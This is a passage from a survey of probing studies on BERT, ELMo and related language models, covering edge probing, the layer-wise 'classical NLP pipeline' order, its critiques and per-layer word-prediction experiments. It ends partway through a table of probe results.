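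In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran the same suite on versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, trained on between 1 million and 30 billion words. About 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on the syntactic tasks. The semantic scores were still rising slightly after 100 million, and Winograd coreference improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion. This matches the earlier ordering of tasks, using a different kind of evidence. Scores on SuperGLUE, a set of general language-understanding tests, rose fastest after most edge-probing scores had levelled off, so most of the suite didn't measure what the models were gaining from the extra text.

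### Supplied spans and repeated examples

Edge probing provides the spans in advance, so the probe doesn't have to find where *strawberry ice cream* begins and ends or decide whether it is an argument of *eat*. A parser has to do both, so Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of complete systems. ELMo's score of 84.6 on constituents means that its vectors distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases and other types once someone has marked the phrases.

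Scores can be much lower when the probe has to find the span. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, placed a question such as "Who took a walk?" before a sentence and trained a linear probe to select the first and last tokens of the answer. With the transformer layers frozen, F1 was 36.4 for their smallest model and 44.7 for their largest. Random layers scored 24 to 26, and fine-tuning the entire largest model raised F1 to 65.8. These models were smaller than BERT-base, and training the probe could also adjust the token embeddings, so having to find the span can't account for all of the gap from ELMo's 90.1 on semantic roles. The results still show that task setup can strongly affect scores that appear to measure a model's knowledge.

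Many test items in the edge probing datasets also occur in the training data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, estimated that memorising training examples could solve 98% of the OntoNotes part-of-speech test, 71% of named entities and 32% of semantic roles, but only 3% of relations. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the context-free probes, which score about 90 on the same task, so the exact percentages may be unreliable.

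With the repeated items removed, a one-hidden-layer probe on BERT-base reached 83% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, against 28% on a BERT with random weights. For semantic roles, the figures were 80% and 51%. On the tagging, entity and dependency-labelling tasks, removing the repeated items lowered the random network's accuracy far more than the trained one's. Repetition had inflated the random network's accuracy, so comparisons on the full test sets may understate what training contributes.

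The suite can also miss changes in a model. In *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?*, Ray Choudhury, Bhutani and Augenstein (2021) fine-tuned BERT-base to answer questions, which should improve how well it represents who did what. Coreference scores stayed between 80.2 and 82.3, compared with 81.2 before fine-tuning. When they trained it on random answers to SQuAD questions, its question-answering score was 7.4, compared with 81.9 when trained on the correct answers, but part-of-speech F1 only fell from 96.1 to 91.7. They traced part of the problem to biases in the probing data. After they corrected for these biases, the fine-tuned models did show the expected improvement.

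### The top layer or all the layers

For GPT and BERT, Tenney and colleagues trained each probe in two versions. One used the top layer joined to the token's starting vector, and the other used the scalar mix. Mixing raised the average score from 83.2 to 84.4 for GPT, from 84.8 to 86.3 for BERT-base and from 84.2 to 87.3 for BERT-large. Without mixing, BERT-large averaged slightly below BERT-base, which has half as many layers. Excluding the noisy Winograd set, BERT-large gained most on constituents, where its score rose from 80.1 to 87.0.

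This choice had already affected one of the paper's conclusions. In the first version, Tenney and colleagues reported that ELMo encoded linguistic structure better than comparable models, but ELMo was the only model whose layers they had mixed. When they mixed GPT's layers too, GPT matched ELMo.

They attribute this to the intermediate layers holding the most useful information for these tasks, and suggest that the top layers may be too specialised in predicting words. The mix alone can't confirm this, because each score combines every layer. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues used the same suite to examine where in BERT each kind of information appears.

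## BERT's layers and the classical NLP pipeline, 2019 and after

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney and colleagues measured how much each layer of BERT contributed to each edge-probing task. They summarised each task with two numbers, one from the scalar mix weights and the other from the scores of a series of probes.

### Two measures of depth

The centre of gravity comes from a single probe with access to every layer. Training gives each layer ℓ a weight s(ℓ), and the centre of gravity is the average layer number under those weights:

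centre of gravity = Σ ℓ × s(ℓ), with the sum running from layer 0 to the last layer.

For a model with layers 0 to 4 and weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted sum of the layer numbers is 0 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0.

Different weights can have the same average. Equal weights of 0.2 also give 2.0, as do weights of 0.5 on layer 0 and 0.5 on layer 4, even though layer 2 then contributes nothing. Tenney and colleagues therefore also measured how far the weights were from equal, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This divergence is 0 bits for the equal weights, 0.2 bits for the original example and about 1.3 bits for the weights on layers 0 and 4.

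The weights are parameters of a probe, so they don't show how well a probe can do at a given depth. To find that out, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes. Probe 0 has only layer 0, probe 1 has a mix of layers 0 and 1, and so on up to a probe with all the layers. If F(ℓ) is the score of probe ℓ, the gain from adding layer ℓ is Δ(ℓ) = F(ℓ) − F(ℓ−1), and

expected layer = Σ ℓ × Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ), with both sums starting at layer 1.

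Suppose the probes score 80, 88, 92, 93 and 93. The gains are 8, 4, 1 and 0, which total 13. Multiplying each gain by its layer number gives 8 + 8 + 3 + 0 = 19, so the expected layer is 19/13, or about 1.5. The calculation excludes the 80 points available without context and the 7 points missing from the final score.

Each probe also uses all the lower layers because BERT may discard information in its higher layers. A probe on one layer alone could then fail on items that a probe on an earlier layer got right. If every item stayed solved after a probe first solved it, the expected layer would be the average layer at which items were first solved. This is only approximately true for F1, which isn't a simple count of items.

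### The order in BERT-large

Equal weights on all of BERT-large's layers would give a centre of gravity of 12.0.

| Task | Expected layer | Centre of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 3.4 | 11.7 |
| Constituents | 3.8 | 13.1 |
| Named entities | 4.6 | 13.2 |
| Dependencies | 5.7 | 13.8 |
| Semantic roles | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Relations | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| Coreference | 9.5 | 15.8 |
| Proto-roles | 9.9 | 12.7 |

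The paper's abstract gives the order as part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and then coreference. Leaving aside relations and proto-roles, which were never steps in the classical pipeline, both measures put part of speech first, constituents next and coreference last. Named entities come before dependencies on both measures, so parsing precedes named entities only if it means constituent labelling. Dependencies come slightly after semantic roles by centre of gravity, but before them by expected layer. On the centre-of-gravity measure, constituents, entities, dependencies and roles all fall within 0.7 of a layer.

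BERT-base produced roughly the same order, with each task at about the same relative depth. This makes it less likely that the order is an accident of one training run, although the two models share their design, objective and training text.

### Early gains and late weights

The measures differ by several layers for every task. Most of the gains in score come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that let a probe predict many labels from a word and a little of its context, so that only the harder items need the later layers.

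The probe uses the same mixing weights for easy and hard items. In the invented example, most of the gain comes at layer 1, but the probe needs layer 3 to reach its full score of 93. If layer 3 also retains what the lower layers contained, a probe with access to all the layers can put most of its weight there, and the centre of gravity will be near 3 instead of 1.5. In BERT, the largest weights tended to be on or just above the last layers that improved the score. The expected layer is therefore closer to the depth at which a typical item becomes solvable, while the centre of gravity is closer to the depth at which the hidden states are most useful for the whole task.

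Part-of-speech tagging is the clearest case of a task made up mostly of easy items. About 89% of the tags are right at layer 0, because most words nearly always have the same tag. The expected layer of 3.4 describes only the small share of tags that context helps with, and is not the layer at which BERT works out the part of speech of most words.

Relations and proto-roles have no clear location. Their scores keep improving through nearly all the layers, which raises the expected layer, but their mixing weights are close to equal, which pulls the centre of gravity towards layer 12. Tenney and colleagues infer that BERT has no localised set of features for these more semantic properties. The weights could also be close to equal because they start equal and these tasks have the fewest training items to move them apart.

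### Toronto the city and Toronto the team

A software pipeline normally can't use a later step to correct an earlier one. To see whether BERT had the same restriction, Tenney and colleagues followed the predictions for individual OntoNotes sentences through the series of probes. They used a heuristic to select ambiguous sentences, since the labels in most sentences barely change.

One of the sentences begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where *smoked* means "beat badly" and *toronto* is a baseball team. At the lowest layers, the entity probe labels *toronto* as a geopolitical entity, which would be right for the city. The semantic-role probe settles on ARG1, the thing acted on, by layer 2 or 3. The entity label changes to organisation, the correct answer, over layers 3 to 7. The semantic-role label therefore stabilises before the entity label, the reverse of the average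 order.

In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", *china today* is the name of a broadcaster. The part-of-speech probe's label changes from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, and the entity label changes from date to organisation in layers 4 and 5. The agent role becomes more likely only from layers 6 to 9. This sentence follows the traditional order more closely, but the probes' initial predictions still change for all three tasks.

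Tenney and colleagues interpret the Toronto example as higher-level information helping to settle a lower-level question. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because the probes for roles and entities are separate classifiers, and information from *playoffs* might have changed the entity label without any contribution from the semantic role. An intervention that altered the role information at layer 3 could distinguish the two explanations. According to the abstract, BERT "often" adjusts the order in this way, but a few selected sentences can't show how often this happens.

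Tenney and colleagues also describe their work as exploratory and limited to one kind of encoder. They note that a probe can miss a pattern that is present, and they recommend combining probes with behavioural tests. Much of the later work examined whether the pipeline order would hold under different conditions.

### Dutch and multilingual BERT

The order could have been peculiar to English. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, tested two 12-layer models on Dutch, BERTje, which was trained only on Dutch, and mBERT, which was trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Their six datasets covered part of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference. For every layer, they trained one probe on that layer alone and another on a mix of it and all the layers below.

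BERTje and mBERT both showed roughly the same pipeline as the English BERT. The weights for part of speech and dependencies were nearly the same on two datasets from different kinds of text. The weights generally rose to a peak in layers 5 to 9 and then fell, and mBERT always peaked earlier than BERTje. De Vries and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the upper layers turn general information back into specific word pieces, and that mBERT may have to start earlier because its vocabulary covers so many languages.

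Some differences between layers were tiny. On named entities, the worst layer's accuracy was 97.9% and the best layer's was 99.1%. Adding a layer sometimes lowered a mixed probe's score on new text. Because the probe still had all the earlier layers, de Vries and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting. An expected layer computed from such scores would include negative gains, which makes it harder to interpret as an average.

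They then examined part of speech more closely, which should be the simplest task. All 26 single-layer probes, 13 for each model, tagged the same 85% of test tokens correctly. On the other 1,720 tokens, the pattern across layers depended on word class. Scores for closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose for about six layers and then levelled off. Noun scores peaked early, while verb scores improved for longer. Adjective and adverb scores fell in the upper layers, and the probes confused nouns with adjectives more often in the second half of both models than in the first.

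A single number for "part of speech" averages over distinctions that become clear at different layers, and some of them become less clear again in later layers. De Vries and colleagues also point out that a centre of gravity marks the peak only if the layer weights are fairly symmetric around it.

### Three theories of semantic roles

A task's place in the order may also depend on the linguistic theory behind its labels. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) examined this for semantic roles, which have several competing theories. In "John gave Mary a book", all of them distinguish the giver, the receiver and the thing given, but they name these roles differently.

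PropBank, the scheme used in OntoNotes, has numbered main roles whose exact meaning depends on the verb. VerbNet has about 30 roles with fixed definitions, such as Agent and Recipient, and groups verbs that behave alike. FrameNet groups words by the situation they describe and defines roles for each situation, such as Buyer and Seller for a purchase. Of the three, PropBank is closest to syntax and FrameNet is closest to meaning. In the English data that Kuznetsov and Gurevych used, PropBank had 5 role labels, VerbNet had 23 and FrameNet had 189.

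Kuznetsov and Gurevych probed mBERT with a linear classifier, using the same sentences throughout and changing only the role labels, which came from PropBank, VerbNet or FrameNet. They gave the verb and its argument separate scalar mixes, so that each could draw on different layers. Under all three schemes, the argument's mix favoured about the same layers as dependency labelling. The verb's mix also favoured these syntactic layers for English PropBank, but for VerbNet and FrameNet it favoured lower layers, which were also the most useful for identifying the word itself. This makes sense, because choosing a VerbNet or FrameNet role requires knowing roughly which group the verb belongs to.

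In German, the PropBank verbs behaved like the FrameNet ones, so the English and German PropBank datasets produced different layer profiles for the same task. Annotators had first labelled the German text with FrameNet, and others later converted those labels to PropBank style. The numbered roles therefore stayed consistent within each FrameNet group, and a probe could benefit from learning the groups.

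The finding that BERT represents semantic roles after syntax therefore depends on using the scheme closest to syntax. With the other schemes, information about the verb comes from lower layers than syntactic information does. Kuznetsov and Gurevych still found a kind of pipeline within role labelling, because older systems also identified the verb's sense first and then used syntax to label its arguments.

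Kuznetsov and Gurevych's results also help explain why proto-roles seemed to be spread across all of BERT's layers. Tenney and colleagues had used one probe for all the attributes, and the spread came at least partly from averaging attributes with different layer preferences. Kuznetsov and Gurevych trained a separate probe for each of eleven attributes. The layer weights for the verb still showed no clear preference, but for the argument, several attributes typical of agents favoured the same layers as dependency labelling. Most of these attributes are also typical of grammatical subjects.

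### Mixing weights and the length of vectors

A larger weight on a layer doesn't always mean that the layer contributes more. Suppose the vectors at layer 0 have length 1 and those at layer 6 have length 10. With weights of 0.5 each, layer 6 dominates the sum. If layer 0 instead had ten times the weight of layer 6, or about 0.91 against 0.09, the two layers would contribute equally, but the centre of gravity would be close to 0.5.

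Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found this problem in XLNet, a relative of BERT that predicts the words of a sentence in varying orders. XLNet's layer-0 vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers. Earlier researchers had concluded from the mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference, but the large weight may only have compensated for the short vectors. BERT's vectors are about the same length in every layer, so the original result is less likely to suffer from this error, although Fayyaz and colleagues warn that even small differences could affect it. Normalising the vectors before mixing them reduces the problem.

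For their own comparison, they probed each layer separately with a measure that rewards a probe for learning the labels from little data, and computed a centre of gravity from those results instead of from mixing weights. On five tasks, the information was generally in lower layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in higher layers in ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words in a text. Results for all three models fell again near the last layer.

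Fayyaz and colleagues think the training objective explains the difference. BERT and XLNet have to produce a specific token at the top layer, while ELECTRA has to classify whether a token fits its context, so contextual information remains useful there. The three models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. It does show that a claim about absolute position, such as "syntax is around layer 4", doesn't hold from one 12-layer model to another.

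### How far apart the words are

Coreference often connects words at opposite ends of a sentence, while a named entity is usually two or three adjacent words. If connecting distant words takes more layers, coreference could appear in later layers than named entities for that reason alone. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) aimed to separate the effect of distance from the effect of task type in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*.

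They defined an item's context length as the distance from the first token of its earliest span to the last token of its latest span. In "The old dog slept", the phrase *the old dog* has a context length of 2, and the link between *dog* and *slept* has a length of 1. They reproduced the expected-layer results on BERT-base for seven tasks, all of Tenney and colleagues' suite except part of speech. They then grouped the test items by context length, such as 3 to 5 tokens or 9 and above, and computed an expected layer for each group. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer items.

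This can produce a false order. Suppose that dependencies have an expected layer of 2 for short items and 6 for long ones, while entities have 3 and 7. Dependencies come earlier at either length. But if 90% of the dependency items are long and 90% of the entity items are short, the overall averages are roughly 5.6 for dependencies and 3.4 for entities, and dependencies seem to come later. (The numbers are invented, and real expected layers don't average quite so simply.)

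Slobodkin and colleagues showed that such a reversal was possible with these tasks. In BERT-base, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range of lengths. But when they used only dependency items of length 9 or more and only entity items of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer. Giving both tasks in a pair the same distribution of lengths turned a near tie into a difference of more than a layer in one case, and removed 86% of the difference in another.

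Choosing the mix of lengths separately for each task can produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. One of them runs from constituents through dependencies, semantic roles, relations, named entities and coreference to proto-roles. That is a small share of the 5,040 possible rankings, and reaching all 196 requires extreme selections that no ordinary dataset would contain. The result shows how much the order can depend on the choice of test items, but it does not show that all orders are equally good.

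The comparisons at matched lengths support parts of the classical pipeline's order. Dependencies came before named entities in every range, and constituents came before semantic roles. Distance therefore explains some but not all of the differences between tasks.

In 2022, Niu, Lu and Penn took the criticism further in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluding that the evidence for separate surface, syntactic and semantic layers was inconclusive. Their probe, GridLoc, also took into account token position, the stage of the probe's training and the random seed, and they found stronger regularities in these than in depth. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) summarises BERT's organisation as "more nuanced than depth alone explains".

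### The part of the order that holds

The best-supported part of the finding is that labels depending mainly on a word and its neighbours, such as part of speech and constituent type, become available at lower layers on average than coreference. Both measures show this in BERT-large, the Dutch and multilingual models follow roughly the same pattern, and the result is consistent with what Peters and colleagues had found in ELMo and related models. None of these studies tested part of speech under the length control, but part-of-speech items are single words, so there is no distance to match.

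The evidence for the order in the middle of the sequence is much weaker. Named entities come before dependencies in BERT-large's overall figures, but after them in BERT-base when the lengths match. Semantic roles draw on different layers depending on who wrote the labels. These results don't support a sequence of five distinct steps, each with its own layers.

It is also unclear whether BERT's later layers build on the results of the earlier ones, as the steps of a pipeline do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, approached this question by removing from BERT-base's final hidden states all the directions from which a linear probe could recover a property, then checking whether word prediction got worse. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered word-prediction accuracy on unmasked text from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions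 lowered it only to 89.7%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not harm prediction, although a probe could recover that information with 85% accuracy before the removal. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries earlier. If so, a probe can still find the information in layers that no longer need it, and neither the centre of gravity nor the expected layer would distinguish those layers from the ones that use it.

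### Newer models

Most of this work concerns BERT and models of about the same age. Li and Subramani extended the layer-by-layer approach to 25 models, from BERT-base to left-to-right models with up to 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 8B. In six languages, they tested for a word's lexeme (its dictionary entry, which *walk* and *walked* share) and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as the past tense, which *walked* and *jumped* share). At every layer, they trained a linear probe and a small network with one hidden layer.

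In English, linear probes recovered inflection with 90% to 100% accuracy at nearly all depths. Lexeme accuracy started at 80% to 100% and declined with depth, most sharply in BERT and the other encoders and least in the larger left-to-right models. In Turkish, which expresses much of its grammar through word endings, lexeme accuracy fell from 95% to 25%. Li and Subramani argue that the models retain grammatical features because these constrain which words can come next, and lose word identity as the hidden states become more contextual. They acknowledge that the gap may partly reflect task difficulty, since there are far more lexemes than inflections and many lexemes are rare.

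The decline in BERT-like models doesn't necessarily contradict Voita and colleagues' estimate that a masked model recovers the input token's identity in its top layers. The figure for encoders averages three models, and one of them, DeBERTa V3, is trained with the same kind of objective as ELECTRA and never has to produce the token at the top. The two studies also measured different things, since a layer can retain a word's identity in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

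Inflection is available early and stays available, which counts against a simple version of the classical pipeline in which morphology belongs to the lowest layers and then gives way to syntax. These results concern only the bottom of the pipeline, so they can't confirm or refute the rest of it.

Li and Subramani also found an obstacle to comparing newer models by their mixing weights. The largest values in the middle layers reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only around 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Such differences in scale would distort a centre of gravity far more than the modest differences within BERT, unless the researcher normalised the layers.

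Evidence on syntax and semantics in newer models is more scattered. Among the studies Li and Subramani review, one located syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers, and another found that Llama and OLMo move from surface features to more abstract ones in their early to middle layers. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes syntax followed by semantics as the emerging consensus for large language models. It used a geometric method, averaging the hidden states of sentences that share a syntactic structure to represent their syntax, and only partially confirmed that order.

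Better syntactic probe scores don't reliably go with better grammar either. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) probed 32 open-weight transformers for syntactic structure and separately tested how well each handled particular English constructions. The probe results did not predict performance on those tests.

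## Retraining the word-prediction output on each layer, 2019

Tenney and colleagues suspected that the top layers of BERT and GPT were too specialised in predicting words to be the best source of linguistic labels. If so, the layers that predict words best should do worse on linguistic probes. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) checked this in ELMo by training two kinds of classifier on each layer, one to predict linguistic labels and one to predict the neighbouring words. Researchers were therefore already getting word predictions from intermediate layers the year before the logit lens appeared.

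### Seventeen tasks on single layers

Liu and colleagues applied linear probes to six models: the original ELMo, the 4-layer LSTM and 6-layer transformer versions of it from *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, GPT, and both sizes of BERT. Their seventeen tasks ranged from familiar ones, such as part-of-speech tagging and coreference, to more demanding ones. In conjunct identification, the probe has to mark the phrases that a conjunction joins, such as *red apples* and *pears* in "red apples and pears". In event factuality, it has to predict whether an event happened. For example, "Ann forgot to lock the door" implies that she didn't lock it, while "Ann forgot locking the door" implies that she did.

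The paper calls a layer transferable if it does well across many tasks. Averaged over nine target tasks, the original ELMo scored 64.40 at layer 0, 79.05 at layer 1 and 77.72 at layer 2. A scalar mix of all three layers scored 78.90, slightly less than layer 1 alone. The averages combine different measures, so they are mainly useful for comparison.

Layer 1's lead over layer 0 comes from training. With random weights, the three layers scored 52.14, 39.26 and 39.39, so the untrained LSTM layers made the labels harder for a linear probe to recover. The lead also seems to require a lot of training text. When Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture to predict words in the much smaller Penn Treebank, the three layers scored almost the same: 66.53, 65.91 and 65.82.

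| Task | ELMo, layers 0 / 1 / 2 | BERT-large, layer 0 / best layer / layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (Penn Treebank) | 93.3 / 97.3 / 96.5 | 89.8 / 96.7 (layers 13 and 14) / 92.6 |
| Semantic tags | 84.0 / 93.8 / 92.4 | 82.3 / 93.8 (layer 13) / 88.3 |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 41.6 / 67.5 / 62.3 | 46.2 / 67.9 (layer 16) / 58.0 |
| Named entities | 64.4 / 82.9 / 82.8 | 54.0 / 84.4 (layer 17) / 74.8 |
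| Conjuncts | 15.6 / 38.7 / 29.1 | 16.7 / 47.8 (layer 17) / 34.4 |
| Event factuality | 52.5 / 73.2 / 72.1 | 52.8 / 76.3 (layer 19) / 72.7 |
| Coreference | 72.9 / 71.3 / 68.5 | 73.8 / 81.1 (layer 21) / 79.4 |

Each layer has 21 scores because some tasks use more than one dataset or label set. ELMo's layer 1 had the highest single-layer score on 19 of them. The transformers had no single best layer, but Liu and colleagues describe the middle layers as the most transferable. BERT's best layers were in the middle or somewhat above it, from 6 to 11 in BERT-base and from 13 to 21 in BERT-large. BERT-large's last layer was no better at part-of-speech tagging than its first contextual layer.

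BERT-large's best layers for each task partly match the pipeline order, with part of speech early and coreference last. But semantic tags, which distinguish meanings within a part of speech, peak as early as part of speech.

The coreference scores conflict with an earlier result from the same 4-layer LSTM, in which Peters and colleagues found that similarity between hidden states identified a pronoun's referent best at layer 4. Liu and colleagues' trained probe did worse with every layer, falling from 73.6% at layer 0 to 68.4% at layer 4, while static GloVe vectors scored 73.0%. The most likely reason is that the test items differed. Peters and colleagues used only pronouns, whereas Liu and colleagues also included names and other nouns, and two mentions of the same thing often repeat a word, which layer 0 represents without context. It was therefore defensible to place coreference in either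 the upper or the lower layers of this network.

### A new softmax for every layer

Liu and colleagues discarded ELMo's trained output step and trained new ones on each layer to measure how much information the layer contains about neighbouring words. Each new output step is a linear probe whose labels are the vocabulary items. Each layer needs one probe for the next word and another for the previous word. The next-word probe can use only the forward half of ELMo's vector, because the backward half has already processed the next word.

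The text came from a part of ELMo's news corpus not used to train the model, with 6.2 million tokens for training the new outputs and 1.6 million for evaluation. Each layer's score was the average of its forward and backward perplexities. The experiment covered the two LSTMs and the ELMo transformer, but not GPT and BERT, because their pretraining code was not public.

The method predicts words, as a vocabulary-space readout does, but it trains a new output for each layer instead of using the model's own output matrix. Alain and Bengio had done much the same with image classifiers. A relearned output can succeed where the original one fails, as with the exchanged coordinates in the toy model. A low perplexity in this experiment therefore shows that a linear classifier can predict the neighbouring words from a layer, but not that the model's own output step could.

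The logit lens keeps the pretrained matrix, as Belrose and colleagues describe. The 2020 post that introduced it, *interpreting GPT*, presents an observation its writer had not seen elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' experiment doesn't contradict this, since they never applied the original matrix to a lower layer.

A training set of 6.2 million tokens is small for retraining a word-prediction output. *Efficient Contextual Representation Learning Without Softmax Layer* (2019) reports that ELMo's training vocabulary had 800,000 words. At that vocabulary size, the output matrix would have about 410 million weights for each direction, and the average word would appear fewer than eight times in the new training text. Liu and colleagues don't state what vocabulary they used. With so little text, the perplexities probably depend heavily on common words and on how easily a new output can learn from a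 layer, as well as on how much information the layer contains.

### Word prediction against linguistic labels

In both LSTMs, perplexity fell from each layer to the next, although layers 1 and 2 of the 4-layer model were very close. The transformer's top layer was also its best, but its middle layers showed no steady trend. The top layer has an advantage in this test because pretraining had already shaped it for a linear output. The gradual improvement across the LSTMs' lower layers is more informative, since the test's design does not guarantee it.

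Liu and colleagues report that, across all three models, the layers better suited to word prediction did worse on the linguistic probes. They argue that because a hidden state has a fixed size, anything a layer adds for the pretraining task leaves less room for information useful in other tasks. On this view, a language model learns linguistic features only because they help it predict words, and its upper layers lose some of these features as they get closer to the prediction.

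The trade-off can only apply above layer 0, because layer 0 has no context and so is poor both at predicting the next word and at most of the linguistic tasks. That leaves two layers in the original ELMo, four in the larger LSTM and six in the transformer, a small sample for inferring a general rule.

In the 4-layer LSTM, too, word prediction and linguistic accuracy moved in opposite directions overall, but not at every step. The first two layers were about equally good at word prediction, but accuracy on the grandparent phrase fell from 81.6% to 77.1% between them. Layer 4 predicted words better than layer 3 and also scored slightly higher on several linguistic tasks, including predicting event factuality and detecting whether two words have a direct grammatical link.

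No one tested whether the upper layers lost information because of limited space. They might still contain it in a form that a linear probe can't recover, and stronger probes did score higher on the four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried them.

In another experiment, they trained the original ELMo architecture on eleven linguistic tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging and labelling grammatical links, instead of word prediction. For nine of the eleven, layer 1 again had a higher average score than layer 2 on the target tasks, usually by about a point. The top layer can therefore transfer less well even when the model isn't trained to predict words, perhaps because it is closest to the output, whatever that output is.

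### Semantics as a by-product

Liu and colleagues argued from these results that the upper layers probably contain some semantic information because it happens to help with word prediction, not because those layers exist to represent meaning. In "The doctor put down her bag because she", for example, a model that has linked *she* to the doctor has a better chance of predicting the next few words.

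ELMo's scores support the negative part of this argument. A second layer specialised for meaning should improve scores on semantic tasks, but scores fell on semantic tagging, event factuality and the classification of semantic links between words. The only semantic task that improved was identifying the role that a preposition marks, which rose by 1.3 points. In BERT-large, scores on the semantic tasks also declined before the last layer, although event factuality and coreference peaked later than most of the syntactic tasks.

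The positive part is harder to assess. Syntax also helps with word prediction, since a plural subject makes a plural verb more likely, so usefulness alone can't explain why semantic information would appear in higher layers. A direct test would require an intervention like the one Elazar and colleagues later used on BERT, and the paper doesn't include one.

### Information about the input and output tokens

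Voita and colleagues examined the same process without linguistic probes. Besides their left-to-right and masked language models, they studied the encoder of a translation system. The encoder converts the source sentence into hidden states, and a separate decoder produces the translation from them. All three models were 6-layer transformers with the same starting weights.

Voita (2019) explains in *Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that a language model uses a token's hidden state both to make the prediction at that token's position and to give other positions information they need. The translation encoder's hidden states serve only the second purpose, because the model doesn't predict any word directly from them. This makes the encoder a useful comparison for the two language models.

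Voita and colleagues estimated the mutual information between hidden states and tokens, which is how much knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the token. To do this, they clustered the states from 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Suppose a text contains only *dog* and *cat*, in equal numbers, so identifying a word takes 1 bit. If the states form two clusters, one for each word, knowing the cluster gives the full bit. If each cluster is three quarters one word and one quarter the other, it gives only 0.19 bits, and if both clusters are evenly mixed, it gives nothing.

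For the left-to-right model, the input token is the current word and the output token is the next one. For the masked model, the input and output tokens are the same in ordinary text, so Voita and colleagues used positions where they had replaced the original token with a random one. If *seven* replaces *dog* in "The old dog slept", the input token is *seven* and the output token is *dog*. In both models, information about the input token fell from layer to layer while information about the output token rose.

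On unaltered text, the masked model first lost information about the current token, then recovered it. Voita and colleagues call these stages context encoding and token reconstruction, and infer that the recovered information comes from the surrounding tokens. The translation encoder also lost information about the current token, but much more slowly than the left-to-right model.

They repeated the token-identity comparison with a method that doesn't depend on clusters. For each of 100 words, they collected 1,000 hidden states and mixed in 9,000 from similar words, such as *are*, *was* and *were* for *is*. They then checked how many of a state's nearest neighbours came from the same word. The results closely matched the first estimates. But both methods detect only differences large enough to affect which states lie close together. The masked model may have kept the token's identity in a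 few coordinates throughout, and only made it more prominent near the top.

### Grammar on the left and right of a word

The nearest-neighbour method also worked for grammatical information. Voita and colleagues used supertags, detailed labels for what a word combines with on each side. The supertag for *pushed* in "Mary pushed John" records that the verb takes a noun phrase on its left and another on its right. In the left-to-right model, the left half of the supertag became more prominent over the lower layers and then faded, while information about the right half developed. The model appeared to compute the structure of the text it had processed and then drop part of it as it formed a prediction.

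This explains more specifically why linguistic probes often do best in the middle of a language model. In the masked model, supertag information also declined in the upper layers. Voita and colleagues connect this decline with Tenney and colleagues' finding that layer weights fall near the top of BERT. The translation encoder had the same number of layers, but its states stayed grouped by supertag near the top. Blevins and colleagues had found a similar contrast in LSTMs, where accuracy on phrase labels rose all the way up a translation encoder but peaked partway up a language model. The training objective is therefore the most plausible cause of the decline, since depth alone can't explain it.

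Voita and colleagues found the same patterns with different random starting weights and with between 2.5 million and 38 million training sentences. They suggest that the patterns help explain why masked models had been more useful than left-to-right models as a basis for other tasks, since the top layers of a left-to-right model have lost much of the information about the text so far and have no access to the words that follow. Liu and colleagues' scores appear to agree. On the tasks with earlier published results, GPT's best layers averaged 75.0, compared with 84.1 for BERT-base. But GPT's lower scores could also reflect its lack of access to later words at every layer, and its training on lowercased text, which makes names harder to recognise. None of the other five models was trained on lowercased text.

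A 6-layer model can't show where token reconstruction would begin in BERT, or how much linguistic information BERT would lose to it. Liu and colleagues' probes indicate that the loss varies even between models with the same objective. BERT-large lost 4.1 points on part-of-speech tagging between its best layer and its last, while BERT-base lost only 0.9.

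## What a probe's accuracy shows, 2019–2022

A probe can score highly either by picking out a property that the hidden states already represent or by learning to work out the labels from other information in them, such as which word stands at that position. Liu and colleagues encountered this ambiguity when they tried stronger probes on the original ELMo. Their tasks included labelling a word's great-grandparent phrase and finding the words that make a sentence ungrammatical.

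| Probe on ELMo's best layer | Great-grandparent phrase | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 67.50 | 29.37 |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1,024 units | 78.80 | 47.45 |
| LSTM, 200 units, then linear | 84.96 | 48.90 |

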